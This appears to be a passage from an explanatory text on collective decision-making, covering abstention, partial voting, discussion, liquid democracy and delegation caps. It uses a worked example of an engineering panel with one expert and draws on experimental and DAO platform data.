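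The same thing can happen when the two options are equally likely beforehand. Suppose Carla, with accuracy 0.8, is the only other voter, and Dora's instrument is broken. If Dora votes anyway, she disagrees with Carla half the time, and a coin toss then decides instead of Carla. Group accuracy falls from 80% to 65%. With an even number of other voters, Dora's vote could only break a tie, where her guess would be as accurate as the coin toss. Voters in a large electorate don't know whether the number of other voters is odd or even, so an uninformed voter does best to abstain.

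### How well informed a voter should be

McMurray (2013), in *Aggregating Information by Voting*, extends the argument to large electorates where everybody has some evidence and nobody is certain. Some people still abstain in equilibrium, even though each of them thinks one option likelier than the other. As with delegation, they follow a cut-off. If t is the cut-off and m is the average accuracy of those who vote, then in a very large electorate

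t/(1 − t) = √(m/(1 − m)).

A person should vote if the log-odds that her signal is correct are at least half those for a voter with average accuracy. The threshold is below the average because her vote matters in two situations. If the other votes are tied, her vote helps as long as her signal is better than a coin toss. If her side is one vote behind, her vote forces a tie, which helps only if her signal is more accurate than the extra one against it. The threshold balances the gain in the first situation against the possible loss in the second.

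If accuracies are equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1, the average accuracy of those who vote is m = (t + 1)/2, and the solution is t = 1/√2, or about 0.707. The 59% of the electorate with accuracy above t vote, including some people who are less accurate than the electorate's average. These people vote however large the electorate is, even though a large electorate contains many people who know more. In another of McMurray's examples, where nobody's accuracy exceeds 0.51, turnout is 56%. If everybody is equally accurate, everybody votes.

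McMurray proves that this level of participation is also best for the electorate. Compulsory voting would add signals but give the weakest as much weight as the strongest.

A voter can apply the cut-off only if she knows her own accuracy. Karge (2026), in *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*, models voters who estimate their accuracy from feedback on practice questions and abstain unless they are sufficiently confident that it exceeds a critical level. For example, a voter who starts with no idea of her accuracy and gets three questions right and two wrong can be about 65% confident that it is above 0.5. Karge suggests 0.5 as the natural critical level for a choice between two options. This level excludes people who do worse than chance, but it is too low by McMurray's rule, under which a person with accuracy 0.55 should abstain if the average voter has accuracy 0.7.

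### Experiments on abstention

In *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory* (2005), Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey tested whether people avoid the curse. They ran four sessions with 14 Princeton students each, and split the students into new groups of seven in each of 30 rounds. The groups had to identify which of two jars the experimenters had chosen. Each jar held six white balls and two coloured ones, red in one jar and yellow in the other. Every student privately drew one ball, so each had a one in four chance of learning the answer for certain and otherwise learned nothing. Each student then voted for a jar or abstained, and everyone in the group earned 80 cents if the majority was right and 5 cents if it was wrong.

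When the jars are equally likely, a group is right 75.7% of the time if its uninformed members vote at random and 93.3% of the time if they abstain. With abstention, the group can go wrong only when nobody has drawn a coloured ball. Uninformed students abstained 91% of the time in this condition, and informed students voted for the correct jar in all 422 cases across the experiment.

People might abstain because they have no opinion, without thinking about when their vote would matter. To test this, Battaglini and colleagues had a computer add two or four votes for the first jar in some rounds. An uninformed student then has reason to vote for the second jar, to cancel a computer vote and let the informed students decide. In equilibrium, uninformed students do this 36% of the time against two computer votes and 76% against four. In the experiment, they did so 43% and 77% of the time. Lack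 of an opinion cannot explain these votes, because the uninformed students knew no more about the jars than before.

The students did less well when one jar was slightly more likely, with a probability of 5/9. Without computer votes, uninformed students should still have abstained, but they voted for the more likely jar 20% of the time.

In these groups some members knew the answer and others knew nothing, so it was clear who should abstain. In *Let the experts decide?*, Morton and Tyran (2011) studied committees whose less informed members also had useful evidence. Such committees can have two equilibria, one in which everybody votes and one in which the less informed abstain. For example, suppose a committee has one expert and two colleagues who are each right 65% of the time. If the expert is right 80% of the time, the committee is right 78.7% of the time when all three vote and 80% when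 both colleagues abstain. If the expert is right 70% of the time, the committee does better when all three vote, because it is then right 74.1% of the time instead of 70%.

When the difference in information was large, Morton and Tyran's groups mostly settled on abstention, which was the better equilibrium. When the difference was small and everybody should have voted, many of the less informed still abstained, a mistake similar to overdelegation. *Corruption in Committees*, a later experimental paper, reports that they did so about half the time. Morton and Tyran conclude that "letting the experts" decide is probably a social norm that people follow whether or not it suits the situation.

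### Why abstention and delegation work differently

In *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance*, Strnad (2025) points out that abstaining is equivalent to dividing one's vote among all those who vote, in proportion to the votes they cast. Abstaining therefore increases the weight of everyone who votes by the same proportion, whereas delegating to one member increases only that member's weight.

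On the original panel, Carla's signal is worth 3.42 ordinary ones, so her vote should count for more than each colleague's. Abstention can achieve this only if all her colleagues abstain. The table shows group accuracy when some of the eight ordinary engineers abstain and the rest vote by their signals.

| Engineers abstaining | Group accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 78.0% |
| 1 | 75.9% |
| 2 | 76.6% |
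| 3 | 74.0% |
| 4 | 75.2% |
| 5 | 72.0% |
| 6 | 74.4% |
| 7 | 70.0% |
| 8 | 80.0% |

Abstention works best when all eight other members abstain and leave the decision to Carla. The panel is then right 80.0% of the time, 1.4 points less than with two delegations. If only some of the eight abstain, the panel is less accurate than if everyone votes. The first abstention lowers accuracy by 2.1 points, because it discards a signal and makes ties possible, while the first delegation raises it by 2.7 points.

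In a committee of thirteen or more with the same accuracies, universal voting is more accurate than Carla alone, so this kind of abstention doesn't help, though delegation still helps a little.

Mooers and colleagues prove a more general difference for committees in which members know only their own accuracy. Some equilibrium with delegation is always better than universal voting, but in some committees universal voting is more accurate than every equilibrium in which anybody abstains. The reason is clearest in a committee of odd size where everybody else votes. A poorly informed member's choice then matters only if the others are tied. If she abstains, a coin toss decides, which is worse than voting on a signal with accuracy of even 0.51. If she delegates, her vote is more likely to go to the side with more experts, which is better than voting herself.

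### When abstention is better

The guarantee does not mean that delegation is always the better of the two. In the committees below, experts have accuracy 0.7, and ordinary members' accuracies are equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 0.7.

| Members | Experts | Universal voting | Best delegation cut-off | Best abstention cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 69.6% | 71.2% | 70.0% |
| 5 | 1 | 71.7% | 73.1% | 72.4% |
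| 9 | 1 | 75.7% | 76.8% | 76.9% |
| 15 | 3 | 83.2% | 84.3% | 84.9% |

Ties explain much of delegation's lead in the smallest committees. In the committee of three, if Ana abstains and Ben votes, a coin toss decides whenever Ben disagrees with the expert. These coin tosses do so much harm that the best plan is for both to abstain, leaving the expert to decide alone. Delegation avoids the problem because the number of votes stays odd. With abstention at the best cut-off, a coin toss settles 17% of decisions in the committee of five and 12% in the committee of nine.

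Abstention does better in the larger committees because it removes the weakest signals and leaves voters who deserve similar weights. The best cut-off in the committee of fifteen is 0.581, so ordinary members who vote have an average accuracy of 0.64. An expert's signal deserves only about 1.5 times the weight of theirs, so giving everyone who votes one vote is nearly right. A delegation would give one expert two votes, which is too many, and several delegations might go to the same expert by chance.

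McMurray's rule predicts this cut-off almost exactly, although it is meant for very large electorates. Voters, including the experts, have an average accuracy of about 0.658, and half the log-odds weight of that average corresponds to an accuracy of 0.581. The cut-off hardly changes with committee size, and is 0.580 with five members. About 40% of ordinary members should abstain in both committees, compared with 21.5% and 16.2% who should delegate. More people can safely abstain than delegate because abstaining doesn't add to anybody's lead over the other voters.

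The order reverses again if the expert is much better than everybody else. If the expert in the committee of nine has accuracy 0.8 and the ordinary members' accuracies stay between 0.5 and 0.7, the committee decides correctly 82.4% of the time when members below 0.55 delegate, while no abstention cut-off gives more than 80.0%. At a cut-off of 0.58, the expert's signal is worth about as much as 2.4 ordinary voters' signals, so counting their votes equally wastes much of her information. When the expert is better still, the choice between the methods hardly matters, since either can leave the decision to her. Mooers and colleagues find a difference of less than 0.01% in a committee of five with an expert at 0.9 and nobody else above 0.7.

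### Mistakes cost less under abstention

The best plans mostly differ by less than one percentage point, but the losses in accuracy from a bad plan vary much more. In the committee of nine with an expert who is right with probability 0.7, a cut-off of 0.55 gives a 75.8% chance of a correct decision under delegation and 76.7% under abstention. At a cut-off of 0.60, where half the ordinary members delegate or abstain, delegation falls to 72.0% while abstention stays at 76.7%. At 0.65, the figures are 70.1% and 74.1%.

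When half of the ordinary members delegate, the expert usually holds about five votes, and the remaining members can seldom overrule her. If half abstain instead, she has one vote among about five. The other four belong to the better-informed half of her colleagues, who can easily overrule her when they agree.

Mooers and colleagues report that, in the committees of both five and fifteen, wrong cut-offs reduce accuracy below that of universal voting more often under delegation than under abstention, and by more on average. If all twelve ordinary members of the committee of fifteen abstain, the three experts decide by majority and are right 78.4% of the time, compared with 76.7% accuracy if all twelve delegate.

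A committee that allows both delegation and abstention can do at least as well as one that allows only one of them, provided its members coordinate on the best equilibrium. If they don't, they may still delegate too much, even though they can also abstain. Dhillon and colleagues study this combined system, whereas Mooers and colleagues allow members to delegate or to abstain but never both.

### Casting part of a vote

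An engineer can in effect cast half a vote by voting after one of the two possible readings and abstaining after the other. Suppose four of the eight ordinary engineers vote to reject if they see a crack and abstain if they don't, while the other four vote to approve if they see no crack and abstain if they do. Each of their readings now changes the margin by one vote instead of two, so Carla, who always votes, has twice as much influence as any of them. When her colleagues' readings split 5–3 against her, the vote is tied, but she would lose if everyone always voted. Group accuracy is 80.2%, slightly better than if all eight always abstained.

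With divisible votes, members can weight their signals directly. Strnad shows that partial abstention, in which each member casts only a chosen fraction of her vote, pools all the members' information when signals are independent and everybody wants the correct decision. On the panel, Carla casts her whole vote and each ordinary engineer casts 1/3.42 (about 0.29) of a vote. Every signal then counts with its correct weight, and group accuracy is 82.3%.

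The panel doesn't need such precise fractions, because any fraction between a quarter and a half of a vote leads to the same decisions. Whole votes would also work if each engineer had three, with Carla casting all three and the others casting one each.

Delegation can also achieve full pooling if votes are divisible, but an ordinary engineer then needs to know that Carla is the expert and how much better she is. With partial abstention, each member needs to know only her own accuracy and a common scale, not whether the panel has an expert. For example, the panel could agree that a full vote stands for accuracy 0.99. Log-odds weights on that scale give Carla 0.30 of a vote and each ordinary engineer 0.09, which is the ratio full pooling requires.

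If the scale is too low, the most accurate member's vote reaches the maximum before it has the weight her accuracy justifies. Strnad proposes setting the scale very high. If a full vote stands for a log-odds weight of 20, a member reaches the limit only if her chance of error is below about two in a billion. Her vote then has too little weight, but the group's chance of error is still no higher than about two in a billion.

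Divided votes also work when accuracies are private. In the committee of three with an expert at 0.7, members who cast the right fractions of their votes reach the best possible accuracy, 71.3%, which earlier seemed to require that all accuracies be public. The best delegation cut-off gives 71.2%, so the improvement in this committee is tiny.

The assumption that people can judge their own accuracy is demanding. If the eight ordinary engineers all believed their accuracy was 0.7 when it was really 0.6, Carla would have only 1.64 times the weight of each. She would lose whenever they split 5–3 against her, and the panel would be right 78.0% of the time, the same as under universal voting, so the entire gain would disappear. If they all thought their accuracy was 0.55, she would have almost seven times the weight of each and would lose only if all eight opposed her. The panel would then be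 right 80.3% of the time, still more than under universal voting.

Strnad's method can also handle evidence that several members share. If Dora and Emil had both read the same instrument, each should give that reading half its usual weight, so that the panel counts it once. To do this, they must know how many others have the same reading, which is harder to learn than their own accuracy.

### Holding back votes

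Partial abstention is also useful when somebody starts with too many votes, as large shareholders do. According to Mooers and colleagues, Bar-Isaac and Shapiro (2020) study when a large shareholder should leave some shares unvoted so that they don't outweigh the information of smaller, independently informed shareholders.

For example, suppose a shareholder with accuracy 0.8 has five votes and eight others with accuracy 0.6 have one each. If she casts all five, the decision is right 81.4% of the time. If she casts only three, it is right 82.3% of the time, the same as with full pooling. Casting fewer votes gives her less control over the result, but if she shares the others' interest, she only wants the decision to be right.

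A delegate could correct some overdelegation in the same way if the rules let her cast only some of her votes. After four delegations on the panel, Carla has five of the nine votes and decides alone, with 80.0% accuracy. If she cast only three, the four remaining engineers would overrule her when they all disagreed with her, and accuracy would rise to 80.5%. The panel would still lack the four delegators' signals, so it would do worse than with two delegations.

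Bouton and co-authors (2022) study partial abstention, in which each voter has several votes and decides how many to use. Dhillon and colleagues argue that delegation has different effects and can sometimes produce better results. Their comparison allows for voters who favour one option whatever the evidence. If all voters share the same aim, know their own accuracy and can divide their votes finely enough, partial abstention already pools their information fully, so delegation cannot improve the result.

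### Comparing evidence before the vote

The nine engineers could simply tell each other what they saw. If five ordinary engineers reported a crack, while the other three and Carla reported that the component was sound, everyone would know it probably was sound and would vote to approve it. When everyone knows every reading and how accurate each engineer is, group accuracy is 82.3%, and the distribution of votes no longer matters.

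When members share a common interest, honest reporting is an equilibrium. If the others report truthfully and the panel follows the combined evidence, a false report from Dora can change the decision only by making the panel choose the option less likely to be correct. Since she gains only from correct decisions, she has no reason to lie. Dhillon and colleagues cite Gerardi and Yariv (2007) for the finding that communication before a vote can improve decisions in such groups, but they doubt that it extends to groups in which some voters may favour one option regardless of the evidence.

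The engineers have to share their accuracies as well as their readings. If they learned only that five readings showed a crack and four didn't, they would reject the component, just as they would under universal voting.

Incomplete discussion can be worse than none. Suppose that only Emil announces his reading before the vote. An ordinary engineer whose own reading disagrees with his has two equally good but conflicting signals, so either vote seems reasonable to her. If she and all the others in her position defer to Emil, the eight ordinary engineers vote as one and outvote Carla. The panel is then right 60% of the time, compared with 78.0% if nobody had spoken. Strnad, drawing on work by Dietrich and Spiekermann (2024), explains that discussion harms a group when one piece of evidence spreads and overrides the rest, but helps when all the evidence reaches everybody.

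Having the expert speak first is safer, but it brings back the coordination problem. If Carla announces her reading, Ana and Ben can copy her vote, which has the same effect as delegating to her. If only two people copy her, the committee has an 81.4% chance of being right, but if four or more do, Carla alone decides the outcome.

### What discussion leaves for delegation

Discussion works better than delegation for a panel of nine that has time to meet, but delegation needs no meeting. Two delegations raise accuracy by 3.4 points, out of the 4.3 that separate universal voting from full pooling. The delegators only have to know who Carla is and that exactly two of them should delegate.

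A group too large for everyone to report in a discussion may still be able to share evidence. Strnad notes that members could submit their preferred option and their accuracy to a program, which would apply the log-odds weights. Each member would make only two entries, however large the group, and with a common interest would have every reason to answer honestly.

The harder obstacle is that many people cannot state their own accuracy as a number, and a program or a meeting cannot weight evidence correctly without an estimate of it. People may still recognise that a particular colleague knows more than they do. An engineer might also base her judgement on experience that she cannot explain quickly, so a colleague can adopt her conclusion more easily than assess her reasons. Delegation is most useful in these conditions, if the expert is clearly more accurate and only a few people delegate.

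Discussion is harder to organise in large committees, but they also have less to gain from it. With Carla and a hundred ordinary colleagues, even full pooling improves on universal voting by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

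## Choosing a delegate among people one knows

Every engineer on the panel of nine knows that Carla is the expert, but in a political party with 10,000 members, nobody knows everyone's accuracy. A member may know only that some of her acquaintances understand a question better than she does. She can give her vote to one of them, who may pass it on to an acquaintance of their own. In *Liquid Democracy* (2021; conference version 2018), Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia asked whether this kind of delegation reliably improves decisions.

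In their model, each member knows some of the others and can tell which of them are more accurate than she is by at least a fixed margin. She may delegate only to those members. Every delegation therefore passes a vote to a more accurate person, and delegations cannot form a circle. This assumption favors delegation, which makes their main result stronger because it is negative.

A delegation rule gives the probability that each member delegates and to whom. Kahng and colleagues call a rule local if it depends only on whom the member knows and which of them are more accurate than she is. Suppose Ana has four acquaintances, two of whom are more accurate than she is. A local rule can have her delegate to one of those two at random, but it cannot have her choose whichever of them holds fewer votes, or the better of the two, because she cannot tell which is better.

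### Do no harm and positive gain

A rule's gain is its group accuracy minus that of universal voting. Kahng and colleagues ask for two things:

- **Do no harm.** For any loss, however small, there is a size beyond which the rule never loses more than that, whatever the network and the members' accuracies.
- **Positive gain.** There is some fixed gain, such as one percentage point, that the rule achieves in at least one possible body of every sufficiently large size.

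The second requirement is very weak, since a rule needs only one favourable case of each size to meet it. It mainly excludes the rule that nobody ever delegates. *Liquid democracy under vote correlation* (2026) adds a stricter measure, which is how much a rule gains when it delegates a given share of the votes.

Delegation can lower a group's accuracy even when every delegated vote goes to a more accurate person. Suppose 100 members with accuracy 0.6 all know the same expert, whose accuracy is 0.8, and know nobody else who is better informed than they are. Their network is a star with the expert at its centre. As in the earlier committee of 101, group accuracy falls from about 98% to 80% if all 100 delegate to the expert, and it would still be 80% if a million members did so. Most of this loss can occur when only a minority delegate. Ten delegations lower group accuracy to about 95%, twenty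 to 86% and thirty to 80%.

Kahng and colleagues proved that no local rule meets both requirements, even a more cautious one that has each member delegate only occasionally. A larger star shows why. The centre still has accuracy 0.8, and 10,000 others each delegate to her with probability 0.1, so she receives about 1,000 votes.

If the others have accuracy 0.50, universal voting is right about half the time. With delegation, the centre's 1,000 votes far exceed any lead that chance is likely to produce among the other 9,000, so she decides the outcome and group accuracy rises to 80%.

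If the others have accuracy 0.52, universal voting is almost always right, because about 5,200 of them vote correctly and that number rarely varies by chance by more than 150. With delegation, only about 4,680 of the remaining 9,000 votes are correct, which is less than half of all votes. The group is therefore wrong whenever the centre is wrong, and its accuracy falls to 80%.

In both cases, each member knows one person who is more accurate. A local rule must therefore treat the two cases alike, so members delegate either in both or in neither.

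The general proof also covers rules under which members delegate only in special circumstances. A rule with positive gain must sometimes make somebody delegate, for example a member with m acquaintances, k of whom are more accurate. Kahng and colleagues construct a large body in which many members are in this position and share the same k more accurate acquaintances. They add isolated members whose accuracy ensures that the group would almost certainly decide correctly if everyone voted, but by a margin small enough for the delegated votes to reverse. The group then fails whenever all k delegates are wrong. If each delegate has accuracy 0.8, this happens 20% of the time with one delegate, 4% with two and 0.8% with three, however large the body. Letting members rank their acquaintances by accuracy would not help, because the k delegates are equally accurate.

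The cut-off rule of Mooers and colleagues is not local, because committee members know the size of the committee and how accuracies are distributed. They use this knowledge to delegate less in larger committees.

### A cap on the votes one person can hold

A coordinator who can see the whole network can prevent the harm by capping how many votes anyone may hold. In the procedure that Kahng and colleagues propose, the coordinator finds the member who could receive votes from the most others and assigns her their votes, up to the cap. The coordinator then sets aside this member and those whose votes she received, and repeats the procedure with everyone else. Nobody passes on a delegated vote, so there are no chains of delegation.

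In the star with 100 outer members, a cap of three votes leaves the centre with two delegations. That is the best number under the single-expert rule, so the group does slightly better than under universal voting.

The procedure meets both requirements if every member's accuracy stays a fixed distance away from 0 and 1, and if the cap rises with the number of members, n, but more slowly than √(log n). That limit grows extremely slowly, from about 2.1 for a hundred members to 3.7 for a million. The proof considers two cases. If universal voting is expected to produce a clear majority either way, capped delegation cannot turn a likely success into a likely failure. If the vote is expected to be close, delegation by many members raises average accuracy enough to outweigh the extra randomness from unequal votes, while delegation by only a few barely changes the outcome.

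The condition on accuracies rules out cases like the following. In a body of odd size, all but two members are always right or always wrong, and those who are always right outnumber the others by one. The last two members have accuracies of 1/3 and 2/3. The group succeeds if at least one of these two is right, which has probability 7/9, or 78%. If the less accurate one delegates to the other, the probability falls to 67%, and a cap of two votes per member does not prevent this.

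Somebody has to enforce a cap on the votes a delegate can hold and decide whose delegations to turn down. According to Kahng and colleagues, Gölz and colleagues (2018) instead let each member name several acceptable delegates. The system then picks one for each member so that the most votes held by any one delegate is as small as possible. In their model, letting members name more than one delegate greatly reduces that number.

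### When votes spread out without a cap

Kahng and colleagues' theorem concerns the worst possible network. *Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy* (Berinsky, Halpern and colleagues, 2025) examines a typical one. In its model, anyone may delegate to anyone else, and members' accuracies are drawn at random from a distribution. The probability that a member delegates depends on her accuracy, and her relative chance of choosing each possible delegate depends on both people's accuracies. Members do not need to know these accuracies, which only influence how they tend to behave.

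Berinsky and colleagues show that delegation almost surely does no harm in a large enough group if it meets two conditions:

1. The largest number of votes held by one person grows more slowly than the group, so that this person's share of the votes shrinks towards zero.
2. Delegation raises the average accuracy of the votes, counting each vote at the accuracy of whoever casts it, by at least some fixed amount.

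The first condition limits the influence of chance. Suppose votes have an average accuracy of 0.6 and nobody holds more than 100 of them. With 10,000 votes, about 6,000 should be correct, with a standard deviation of at most 500. The 5,000 needed for a majority is therefore at least two standard deviations below the expected number. With a million votes, it is at least twenty standard deviations below. If one person always held a tenth of the votes, that person's mistakes would never average out, however many votes there were.

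For positive gain, Berinsky and colleagues require a case in which delegation raises average accuracy from below one half to above it, so that a large group goes from almost surely wrong to almost surely right. This cannot happen in the common-interest committee, where nobody's accuracy is below one half. A large committee of this kind is usually right even without delegation, so the theorem's main use there is to show that delegation will not ruin the result.

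Berinsky and colleagues then prove that three kinds of behaviour meet the conditions, as long as accuracies vary continuously.

In the first, each member delegates with the same probability, always to a randomly chosen person who is more accurate. Delegates may delegate too, so a vote can pass through several people. Someone who already collects many votes is more likely to receive the next one, because delegating to any of her followers also sends the vote to her. If half the members of a group of 10,000 delegate, the most accurate member has only about 113 votes on average. If 90% delegate, she has about 4,100. Her share still shrinks towards zero as the group grows, but much more slowly than when half delegate.

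In the second, less accurate members are more likely to delegate, and they pick their delegates completely at random. Nobody then holds more than a small multiple of log n votes. Average accuracy still rises, because better-informed members are more likely to keep voting. Suppose half the members have accuracy 0.5 and delegate 75% of the time, while the others have accuracy 0.7 and delegate 25% of the time. Those who vote have an average accuracy of 0.65, compared with 0.60 for the whole group.

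In the third and most general kind of behaviour, members delegate with a fixed probability and are somewhat more likely to choose an accurate delegate than an inaccurate one. Again, no member holds more votes than a small multiple of log n.

These results apply to very large groups, and a committee can satisfy both conditions and still lose accuracy. With 101 members, the random delegation in the second example lowers group accuracy from about 98% to roughly 94%. The votes are more accurate on average, but some people hold several, so the outcome is only about as reliable as a vote among 25 people who each have accuracy 0.65. In a group of 1,001, direct voting and delegation are both almost always right.

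Revel (2023), in *Diversity and Expertise in Representative Governance*, concludes that even if a society could identify its most accurate members and let only them decide, the best number of voters would grow in proportion to the population.

*In Defense of Fluid Democracy* (Halpern, Halpern and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the theory that also circulated as *In Defense of Liquid Democracy*, concluded that decentralised delegation is "inherently self-regulatory". The 2025 version says only that it "can be". The weaker claim is safer, because the theory does not rule out a real group that resembles a star, with one famous member whom everybody knows.

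### How groups of acquaintances delegate

To find out how people choose, Berinsky and colleagues ran six experiments in 2022 with 168 participants. The groups had between 14 and 50 members and met in places such as classrooms and company workshops, so that participants had some idea of what the others knew. Each task consisted of eight yes-or-no questions on a topic. In one task, participants identified the country a landmark was in, and in another they predicted football results. The first five experiments had four tasks each, and the last had twelve.

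Participants learned the topic of a task but not its questions, then chose either to answer for themselves or to delegate to somebody in the group. At the end, they answered the questions they had delegated. Berinsky and colleagues could therefore work out how each group would have decided if everybody had voted. They also estimated each participant's accuracy on each task, allowing for the difficulty of the questions.

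Participants delegated 505 times out of 1,096, or 46% of the time, with rates ranging from 22% on one task to 80% on another. Votes tended to move to more accurate people. Less accurate participants delegated more often; according to the fitted curve, a participant with accuracy 0.5 delegated about 57% of the time, and one with accuracy 0.9 about 35%. Those who delegated were also more likely to choose accurate people. Both tendencies were weak, with a correlation of −0.17 between accuracy and delegating, and a rank correlation of 0.17 between a person's accuracy and the chance of being chosen, where 1 would be a perfect match.

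Votes were usually spread fairly widely. Of the participants who voted directly, 15% received one delegation, 6% received two and about 5% received five or more. The number of people who together controlled half the votes was roughly the square root of the number of voters, or about seven in a group of 50. Berinsky and colleagues found evidence of concentrated power in only one of the 32 combinations of group and task. But in one experiment, a single participant received more than half of the votes and so decided alone. Only four delegation circles formed, each between two people who had named each other.

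Berinsky and colleagues conclude that groups were more likely overall to find the right answer with delegation than with direct voting. They report only the direction of this effect in the article and leave the comparison of group accuracy to an online appendix. The experiments were also too small to measure a modest gain precisely, as they produced only 256 group decisions (32 combinations of eight questions each). If the two methods disagreed on a tenth of these decisions, the standard error of the difference would be about two percentage points, which is as large as most of the gains that theory predicts. The true uncertainty would be greater, because all eight decisions in a task depend on the same delegations.

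The participants were not paid for correct answers, so they had less reason to choose carefully than the members of a real committee. But they knew one another, and nobody told them who the experts were. The experiments are therefore better evidence about how people find experts than about how many votes people should give them.

### Estimating a member's accuracy

A committee could also measure its members' accuracy directly, most simply by testing everyone on questions like those it has to decide. But short tests are unreliable. Suppose the nine engineers each examine ten components whose condition is already known. Carla, with accuracy 0.8, gets eight right on average, and each of her eight colleagues, with accuracy 0.6, gets six right. The probability that at least one colleague scores higher than Carla is still 38%. If the panel takes the top scorer as its expert and breaks ties at random,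 it picks Carla only 47% of the time.

Suppose that two of the others, chosen at random, delegate to the top scorer. If the top scorer is Carla, the panel is right 81.4% of the time. If it is somebody else, the panel is right 69.1% of the time on average, partly because Carla may be one of the two who delegate. Overall, the panel is right 74.9% of the time, three points less than if it had skipped the test and let everybody vote.

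| Basis for choosing the delegate | Probability of choosing Carla | Group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No delegation | – | 78.0% |
| Ten test questions | 47% | 74.9% |
| Fifty test questions | 92% | 80.4% |
| Accuracies known | 100% | 81.4% |

The panel needs about 25 questions per member before this kind of delegation is as good as universal voting.

A short test can also make an ordinary member look like an expert. If all nine engineers had accuracy 0.6, the highest of their nine scores would average 8.2 out of ten, so the top scorer would look just like Carla. If two members delegated to that person, group accuracy would fall from 73.3% to 66.9%. The committee should therefore adjust a high score towards the group's average before acting on it. Even if the panel knows that exactly one member is an expert with accuracy 0.8 and the rest have accuracy 0.6, a member who gets nine out of ten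 has only a 45% chance of being that expert, judging by her score alone.

Halving the error in a test's estimate of a member's accuracy takes four times as many questions. When Becker and colleagues tested a search for good delegation patterns, the search used accuracies known to within 0.05. Even a standard error of 0.05 requires 96 questions for a member with accuracy 0.6.

Manfredi (2026), in *Endogenous Epistemic Weighting under Heterogeneous Information*, proposes using test scores to set voting weights, so that nobody has to give up a vote. Members write questions, review one another's, and answer a random selection of those they neither wrote nor reviewed. Wrong answers count against them to cancel the benefit of guessing, and nobody's weight can exceed a fixed limit.

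In the simplest version, with two possible answers per question, a member's weight is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. After a very long test, Carla's weight would be 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and each colleague's would be 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Her weight would be three times a colleague's, which is close enough to the ideal multiple of 3.42 for full pooling on the panel of nine. After a short test, the weights would be much less reliable. Manfredi also considers formulas that reward high scores more steeply, but they need longer tests because they magnify measurement errors. The proposal is a mathematical model that nobody has tried in practice, and it assumes that members do not manipulate the questions or the reviews.

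Track records avoid the risk that a test might measure the wrong skill, but they accumulate slowly and are often incomplete. If the engineers approve a cracked component, it may fail in service and expose the mistake, but a sound component they reject never flies, so nobody discovers the error unless someone takes the part to pieces. A member who always delegates leaves no record. A committee can fill this gap by writing down every member's reading before the vote, including those it will not count, much as Berinsky and colleagues had participants answer the questions they had delegated.

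Colleagues' opinions of one another draw on years of working together, which no short test can replace. In the experiments, these opinions led to better-informed delegates, but only slightly more often than chance. Colleagues may also agree about someone for poor reasons, such as rank or confidence, and people tend to overrate experts even when they know exactly how accurate the experts are. A committee could use colleagues' opinions to decide whom to test at length, which would take less time than giving everybody a hundred questions.

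### What the records of real platforms show

On real platforms, delegated votes are often much more concentrated than in these experiments. The best-known case is the German Pirate Party, where a linguistics professor received so many delegations that, according to *Der Spiegel*, his vote was "like a decree". Kling and colleagues (2015) studied the party's LiquidFeedback platform and found that delegations became more concentrated over time (summarised in Li and Pournaras, 2026, *Resilient Liquid Democracy*). They also found, as Kahng and colleagues report, that the most powerful members voted reasonably and did not abuse their position. This is reassuring about those members' motives, but a well-meaning delegate can still be wrong.

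Li and Pournaras attribute the concentration of delegations partly to members being able to see who already has many. Randomised experiments in other settings have shown that visible popularity attracts more support. LiquidFeedback let members see one another's delegations, and Google's internal system also displayed voting and delegation activity. If people copy earlier choices, a delegate's popularity is weak evidence of her accuracy, and Berinsky and colleagues' assumption that members choose independently no longer holds.

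Li and Pournaras propose keeping delegations secret until the count. Each member would also list substitute delegates and a vote of their own to use if none of their delegates voted. When popular delegates dropped out in simulations based on real voting data, this reduced the share of votes lost from 26% to 3%.

DAOs, the blockchain organisations, provide more data because they record their votes publicly. Strnad cites a study by Feichtinger and colleagues (2023), which found that in 17 of 21 DAOs, fewer than ten token holders or fewer than ten delegates together controlled more than half of the voting power. Participation was also very low. But DAOs usually give one vote per token, so somebody can hold many votes by owning many tokens. Concentration alone therefore does not show that members delegate too much.

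Andrew Hall and Sho Miyazaki studied delegation in 18 DAOs. Hall summarized the research in *What happens when anyone can be your representative?*, which he wrote for a16z crypto, a venture investor in the field. They report that delegates who vote more actively attract more tokens, and that websites where members can find a delegate raise participation. They conclude that liquid democracy has potential but needs the right infrastructure, incentives and culture. Activity matters because a delegate who never votes wastes the votes they were given, but a delegate can vote on every proposal without being well informed.

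These records contain detailed information about who holds votes but very little about whether decisions were correct. Many of the decisions had no correct answer. Google's employees voted on T-shirt designs and logos for charity events, among other things, and the members of a political party often disagree about aims as well as facts. Where there was a correct answer, it is usually unknown how the rejected option would have turned out. For DAOs run for profit, Strnad suggests counting as correct whichever option leads to the higher token price, but the price can be observed only under the option that won.

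The records also do not show how delegators would have voted themselves, because platforms do not ask them. Without those votes, nobody can make the most important comparison here, between what was decided and what universal voting would have decided. A platform could collect these votes by asking delegators for an uncounted vote on questions whose answers will later become known, such as whether a project will meet its deadline.

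## Shared errors, costly information and conflicting interests

The advice that two engineers should delegate to Carla assumes that the errors in members' readings are independent, that readings take no effort or money to obtain, and that everybody wants the correct decision. Any of these assumptions can fail, and each failure changes how many votes Carla should hold.

### Ordinary members with a common source

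Suppose the eight ordinary engineers share four instruments in pairs, and both members of a pair always get the same reading. Each is still right 60% of the time, and Carla, who has her own instrument, is still right 80% of the time. Universal voting now counts each shared reading twice, and group accuracy falls from 78.0% to 75.2%.

Carla's signal is still worth 3.42 ordinary readings, so she should lose only if all four instruments contradict her. Delegation gives this result if three engineers who use different instruments delegate to her. Carla then holds four votes, and the five engineers who still vote have readings from all four instruments. The panel reaches full pooling because each delegator's partner still votes on the reading they share.

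| Delegations to Carla | Group accuracy |
|---|---|
| None or one | 75.2% |
| Two, from engineers with different instruments | 77.9% |
| Two, from engineers with the same instrument | 79.2% |
| Three, from engineers with different instruments | 80.5% |
| Four or more | 80.0% |

The best number was two when the readings were independent. Carla deserves more votes here because her colleagues have less evidence between them than they did then. Statisticians estimate the effective number of independent judgments as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of members and ρ is the average correlation between them. In this example ρ is 1/7, since each engineer's reading matches that of one colleague in seven, and the formula gives four independent judgments.

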